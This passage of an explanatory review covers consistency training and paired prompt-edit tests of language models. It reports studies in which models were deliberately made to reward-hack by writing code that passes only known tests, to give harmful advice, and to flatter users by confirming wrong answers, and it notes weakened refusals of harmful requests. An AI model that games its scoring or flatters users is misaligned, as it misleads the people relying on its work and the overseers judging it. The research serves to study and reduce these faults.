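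The training objective explains this. Ignoring the cue gives the lowest loss under all four methods, whether the cue is right or wrong. In the training data, 239 cues named the correct answer. Gemma's target was its own answer to the clean prompt, and on 144 of those 239 questions that answer was wrong. On those questions, BCT trained Gemma to reject a correct cue in favour of its own mistake.

Choosing targets more carefully did not stop BCT from weakening the influence of helpful cues. In one variant, Gupta and colleagues used the known correct answers to choose the targets. They kept right targets, replaced wrong ones when the cue was right, and dropped the other wrong ones. On Gemma, the influence of right cues still fell as much as that of wrong cues, and both fell less than with ordinary BCT. They point to more promising work with reinforcement learning, in which the cue is right half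 the time and the model is rewarded for correct answers. Models trained this way keep their performance when the cue is right.

The effect of training also depended on where the cue appeared. In training, it always came before the question. With the cue at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence on either model, and BCT made Llama more likely to follow a wrong cue than before training. RMCT on Llama held up best. Training with cues in four places made BCT work for cues at the end, but on Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the front.

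This dependence on position suggests that the models learned something narrower than "ignore opinions", as does an inspection of their internals. In the original models, a few attention heads, components that copy information from one part of the prompt to another, carry cues to the answer. Training weakened this route but did not remove it. When Gupta and colleagues reset those heads in the trained models to the values they take on the prompt without the cue, they corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue errors. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

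The experiment used two small models that answered with a single letter, while BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason in writing first. Several of the comparisons between right and wrong cues were exploratory. But the researchers had predicted in advance that every method would reduce the influence of correct cues, and they did in every training run on both models.

### Models that start with a fault

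The studies described so far began with models that mostly behaved well on clean prompts. Africa and Mani instead tested consistency training on models that already had a fault. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven consistency methods to the resulting 108 models. In five of the methods, the model writes or chooses its own training answers. The other two are ACT and BCT.

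The faults were:

- **Reward hacking:** the model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, for example by writing code that passes only the known tests.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as reckless financial tips, makes the model harmful on unrelated subjects.
- **Spurious correlation:** the model learns that restaurant reviews mentioning "ambiance" go with certain ratings, a pattern that the test reverses.
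- **Sycophancy:** the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

The sycophantic models were fine-tuned on data in which the user's answer was always right and the model always confirmed it. The data had no examples of disagreement, so the models also confirmed wrong answers. This excessive invariance came from ordinary fine-tuning, before any consistency method was applied.

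For ACT and BCT, the table gives the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, and the share of 20 runs in which it fell:

| Fault | ACT | Runs improved | BCT | Runs improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | 100% | −48.5 | 95% |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | 95% | −17.5 | 95% |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | 30% | −13.2 | 70% |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | 10% | +10.0 | 35% |

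BCT and ACT both sharply reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but ACT clearly increased sycophancy. Sycophancy also rose with BCT, but that could be chance, since it fell in 7 of the 20 runs.

Training a model to match its own behaviour on clean prompts can make a fault either rarer or more common, because the procedure doesn't check whether that behaviour is good. If a fault appears on 10% of clean prompts and 60% of wrapped ones (the same prompts with a cue added), training pulls the 60% down towards 10%. If it appears on 90% of clean prompts and 70% of wrapped ones, the same training pulls the 70% up towards 90%.

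Africa and Mani think that reward hacking is brittle and sycophancy is stable. Their sycophantic models kept to a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while their reward-hacking models used a different trick on each task. They also compared the answers that an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model wrote for the same prompts. The divergence between the models' answers was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This supports their view only indirectly, because it compares two models and does not test how steady one model is when its prompt changes.

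To separate the effect of consistency from that of fine-tuning, they trained some of the faulty models on their own single most likely answer to each prompt, without comparing or choosing between answers. This cut reward hacking by 7.1 points and sycophancy by only 0.7. A method that has the model revise its own draft raised sycophancy by 7.8 points, and one that picks the most confident of three answers raised it by 4.2. They conclude that learning from a model's own answers accounts for much of the drop in reward hacking, and that selecting or refining answers drives the rise in sycophancy.

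That conclusion applies to the five methods that generate answers. The control experiment did not include ACT or BCT, which reduced reward hacking by far more than 7 points and raised sycophancy. These two methods do not choose between answers, so their effects need another explanation.

Africa and Mani's results seem to contradict those of Irpan and colleagues, who found that ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary aligned models whose clean answers were seldom sycophantic, and for jailbreaks they also discarded every pair in which the model had not refused the clean request. Africa and Mani's models were sycophantic before consistency training, so the reference answers were often sycophantic too. In their example of a training pair, though, the clean prompt only asks for a calculation and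 contains no user opinion to agree with. The sycophancy may have shown up there as the stock phrases of praise, but Africa and Mani do not establish this.

The difference between base and instruction-tuned models fits the same account. Instruction tuning is the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned versions (−0.2 points). Most people use instruction-tuned models, so the headline figures overstate the risk for them. Africa and Mani still recommend testing after consistency training, because developers increasingly start from base models and the protection may vary with how a model was tuned.

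After consistency training, the models also refused dangerous requests less reliably. Their average score on a separate test of harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also erode safety training, so consistency may not be the cause.

Africa and Mani built the faults on purpose, and faults that arise by accident in a commercial model may be more or less stable. Language models judged many of the outcomes, and the largest models had only one run per condition. The researchers did not test a model that deliberately hides its aims from its developers. They expect such a fault to be coherent, which by their account would make consistency training more likely to strengthen it than to remove it.

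## Tests of deployed language models on harmless and meaningful edits

The fine-tuning experiments compared a model before and after consistency training. Users of a commercial model can't make that comparison, so they can judge the model only by editing prompts and seeing how the answers change. Most tests of this kind use only harmless edits, so they detect oversensitivity, but a model that overlooks every real change would also pass them.

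### Testing for both errors

A paired test makes two copies of each input, one with a harmless edit and one with an edit that changes the correct answer. Software engineers use a similar method, metamorphic testing, which checks whether two outputs of a program are related as they should be. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes 191 such relations for language tasks. Some require the same output after an edit such as a paraphrase, while others require a different output after an edit such as changing "Anna employs Ben" to "Ben employs Anna". In about 560,000 tests of 36 relations, three older models had an average failure rate of 18%, with rates of up to 80% on a single relation.

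Suppose the clinic has 100 notes like "Patient reports no chest pain", and three models that all classify them correctly as routine. The clinic then tests each model on a copy of every note with a typo and a copy without the "no". The results, which are invented, might be:

| Model | Same answer after a typo | Oversensitivity | Excessive invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "routine" | 100% | 0% | 100% |
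| Reads carefully | 96% | 4% | 8% |
| Changes 30% of its answers after any edit | 70% | 30% | 70% |

A typical consistency score measures how often a model gives the same answer after a typo, so the useless model that always answers "routine" ranks highest. Averaging the two error rates, for changing the answer after a harmless edit and keeping it after a meaningful one, gives both that model and the erratic one 50%. Reporting the rates separately shows what is wrong with each. If a model changes its answer equally often after both kinds of edit, its two error rates always add up to 100%, so only a sum well below 100% shows that it can tell the edits apart. The clinic also needs the accuracy on unedited notes, since a model can be consistently wrong.

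Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, point out the same flaw in their own test. They asked eight models from 2026 to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short stories, then asked again after adding irrelevant details, emotional anecdotes or unrelated chat history. The number of features often changed, but the content stayed similar. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the lists for the original and edited versions scored 0.80 to 0.86 on average, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated stories.

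This is good evidence against severe oversensitivity. However, Kilov and colleagues note that a model giving generic, template-like answers would score as perfectly invariant. They made no edits that changed the morally relevant facts. A model would probably produce more similar lists for two versions of a story that differ in one decisive fact than for two unrelated stories, so it could pass their threshold and still miss the fact.

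Some models output a score, such as how well a caption fits a picture, instead of an answer. For these, *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines two measures. The invariance error is the average absolute difference between the scores of a caption and its paraphrases. The positive rate is the share of contradictory captions that score lower than the correct one. If a picture of a red car scores 0.30 with "a red car", 0.29 with "a car that is red" and 0.31 with "a blue car", the invariance error is only 0.01, but the wrong caption gets the highest score.

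Measuring how a model responds to a meaningful edit also requires a baseline, because any edit might have changed its answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%, and the difference between the two rates was too small to distinguish from chance. They then reanalysed MedPerturb, a dataset on which Gourabathina and colleagues had found that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect beyond the paraphrase baseline.

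The baseline changed a similar share of the tokens as the edit being tested, since longer edits tend to change more answers. KL and JS divergence detected real effects far better than counts of changed answers. For example, a count misses a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, because the answer stays the same.

### Harmless edits still change answers

*Brittlebench* is a large test of harmless edits from Meta. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in eight standard benchmarks and measured how much accuracy fell. The table shows the loss in percentage points from the most damaging edit of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

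| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level edits | Extra symbols around the prompt | Added persona, emotion or explanation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

One of the word-level edits deletes common small words, which could change the meaning. Romanou and colleagues therefore had a language model check samples of every edit and three experts check the riskiest edits. In 99.8% of the checked cases, the edited question kept all the information needed to answer it.

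They also split the variance in each model's results into two parts. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

variance of Y = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Differences in difficulty cause variance between questions, and different wordings of the same question cause variance within it. Suppose a model answers two questions in four wordings each, getting one right every time and the other right twice. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is between the questions and 0.125 is within them, so two thirds of the variance comes from wording.

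On this measure, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once and could not separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness in the model's output. As with other consistency measures, a model that always picked option A would get a perfect score.

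Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, but the most harmful word-level edits still lowered its accuracy by 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 points without written reasoning. A single kind of edit also changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

Some supposedly harmless edits are not harmless. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models and found that replacing words with synonyms lowered scores on the MMLU exam by an average of 7.72 points, compared with 1.64 points for changing sentence structure. But one of its examples changes the answer "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The first phrase is the established name of the psychologist Abraham Maslow's theory, so a model that is less likely to choose the second is not simply reacting to noise. Synonym replacement also lowered most models'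 scores by 3 to 6 points on a reading test in which the answer in the passage had to stay unaltered, so invalid synonyms probably explain only part of the drop on MMLU.

Average accuracy can also hide oversensitivity. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reports that vaguer coding prompts had almost no net effect on one benchmark, because the models started solving about as many problems as they stopped solving. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes the same pattern with paraphrases. A test should therefore count how many answers go from right to wrong and from wrong to right, as well as the change in total accuracy.

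### Judges that depend on the wording

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) reworded the grading instructions in four ways and compared the grades that the same model gave to the same answers under the original instructions and each rewording. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

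Five models had a self-agreement score of 0.89 when the instructions stayed the same. When the instructions were reworded, agreement averaged 0.40 in the breakdown by task, though the study's text gives an overall figure as low as 0.24. Ten people who graded answers under the same rewordings reached 0.80. In a comparison of four models on factual questions, rewording the judge's instructions changed 43.3% of the ranking positions, but in one dialogue test it changed none.

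The rewordings were close but not identical in meaning, and people rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average. For example, one version used the standard "understandable" and another the stricter "clear and easy to comprehend". But the human graders saw the same differences and agreed much more than the models did, so the wording alone does not explain the models' instability. Which wording the judge received hardly affected its correlation with human grades, so rewording harms individual grades more than averages.

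Judges can also keep their verdict when an edit should change it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports a paired test of seven judges, with a threshold set for each so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of these edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56.1% of them. The two average error rates add up to about 74%, compared with 100% for a judge that responds equally often to both kinds of edit, so the judges could tell the two kinds apart, but not well.

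These results add to the doubt about letting a language model decide which prompts are equivalent, as Pres and colleagues suggest.

### Flipped words in programming problems

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025), an early paired test of commercial models, used 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The researchers made up to ten successive edits of one kind to each problem. The edits deleted words, replaced a common word with obscure jargon, or flipped a key word, such as "max" to "min". Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 11,853 programs, which the researchers ran on the original problems' tests. If a program still passed after a flip, they took this as a sign that the model had ignored the flip.

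After the flips, 54% of the programs failed the old tests and 46% still passed. Ismailov and Asanova conclude that the models had adapted in only 54% of cases. This result covers a small part of the data, about 1,290 programs from three models, because the researchers ran the other three models, which used extended reasoning, only on problems whose descriptive function name they had replaced with a neutral one.

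Passing the old tests is an imperfect sign that a model ignored an edit. The pass rate can understate how often this happened, because the models failed 8–15% of the problems even before any edit. If they failed the original problems equally often when they ignored a flip, a 46% pass rate would mean that they ignored 50–54% of the flips. The pass rate can also be too high, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the flips with instructions to make the old tests fail, and nobody checked that they did. If a flip left the correct program unchanged, a model could take the edit into account and still pass the old tests. Failing the old tests doesn't show that a model solved the new problem either, since its program could be wrong for both versions.

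The flips also accumulated. Pass rates for most models fell below 30% by the tenth flip, so they must have been above the 46% average earlier. The response to the first flip was therefore probably weaker than the 54% that the paper presents as the response to a single flipped word.

Memory is another likely explanation. LeetCode problems and their solutions are widely available online, so a model may recognise a problem and write the program it has seen before. The function name gives a strong hint. When the researchers replaced it with a neutral name, the median pass rate after flips fell from 46% to 34%. In some cases the original name may also have contradicted the flipped text, for example by mentioning a maximum when the problem now asked for a minimum, which would have given the model a reason to follow the name instead.

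Ismailov and Asanova also report that models still passed 85% of the time after losing 90% of the prompt. But their method removes 10% of the remaining words at each step, which leaves 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the text after ten steps. Unless the software worked differently from the description, the models still had about a third of the prompt, rather than a tenth.

The paper also describes reasoning models as less sensitive to edits than ordinary ones. After jargon edits, the reasoning models passed the old tests 4 percentage points more often, a significant difference. After word flips, the gap was 1.6 points and not significant. The jargon result is hard to interpret. For example, when "characters" became "phonemes" in a problem about counting the segments of a text, every model still split the text at the spaces, as a human programmer might reasonably have done.

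### Newer paired tests

Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, avoided the problem of unchecked edits. They translated logic puzzles into formal notation, changed one logical operator, such as "or" to "and", and used a solver to compute the correct answer to the new puzzle. A language model then rewrote the changed sentence in English. For puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given statements, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

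| Model | Answer stays the same | Answer changes | Share of changed puzzles with the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +3.6 | −23.3 | 27.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | +5.3 | −21.3 | 42.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.1 | −22.7 | 15.9% |

All three models handled edits well unless they changed the answer. Qwen3 lost about as much accuracy as Gemma but repeated the old answer much less often, so more of its errors probably came from difficulty with the new puzzle rather than excessive invariance. On object-ordering puzzles, the losses were smaller, at 13.0 points for Gemma and 0.3 for Qwen3. These are small open models, and the results may not hold for larger ones.

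Larger models show a similar weakness with riddles. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 well-known riddles and altered versions without the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 people who took the same test got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones.

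All nine models answered without extended reasoning, but earlier results suggest that reasoning might not help much. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports that scores on simple school-level problems often fell by more than 60% when a condition changed subtly, even for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. Telling the models in the prompt that the problem was correct as written helped somewhat but generally lowered their scores on the original problems. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), a model changed "permanently infertile" to "temporarily infertile" in a puzzle about breeding rabbits, which turned the puzzle back into the familiar one.

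The most recent models do better, at least on one kind of task. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) describes a test that pairs impossible engineering problems with solvable twins and counts correct rejections separately from false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored six on each of five problem types, while the older Opus 4.8 scored between zero and four. On one type, Opus 5.5 also answered all six solvable twins correctly and Opus 4.8 answered four, so the newer model improved on impossible problems without starting to reject solvable ones. The samples are small, and an outright contradiction may be easier to notice than a missing "no".

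*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reports a less encouraging result, though for older models. The models decided whether patients qualified for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the record so that the stated reasons no longer applied. GPT-5 then changed its verdict in 59.5% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 65.0%, so a doctor who corrected the record would often have received the same rejection. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been right, because a patient can fail a condition that the model did not mention. Another model checked the edited records for contradictions, and it may have made mistakes.

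### Why the cause stays unknown

None of these results shows whether consistency training caused the errors. Developers rarely disclose whether they used it, so outsiders cannot tell which commercial models had it. Comparing an older model with a newer one does not help, because their size, data and training all differ.

The riddle study offers direct evidence that memorised answers can also cause excessive invariance, even without a consistency penalty. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

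To find the cause, researchers would need to give the same paired test to two copies of a model, one trained with the penalty and one without. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison for synonym training in small classifiers, and open models make such a test possible at a larger scale. Even then, the error rates would depend on the edits the testers chose. If a model overlooks 10% of deleted negations in a test, the effect in practice depends on how often they occur, which may be rarely in daily use or, in the clinic, in nearly every note.
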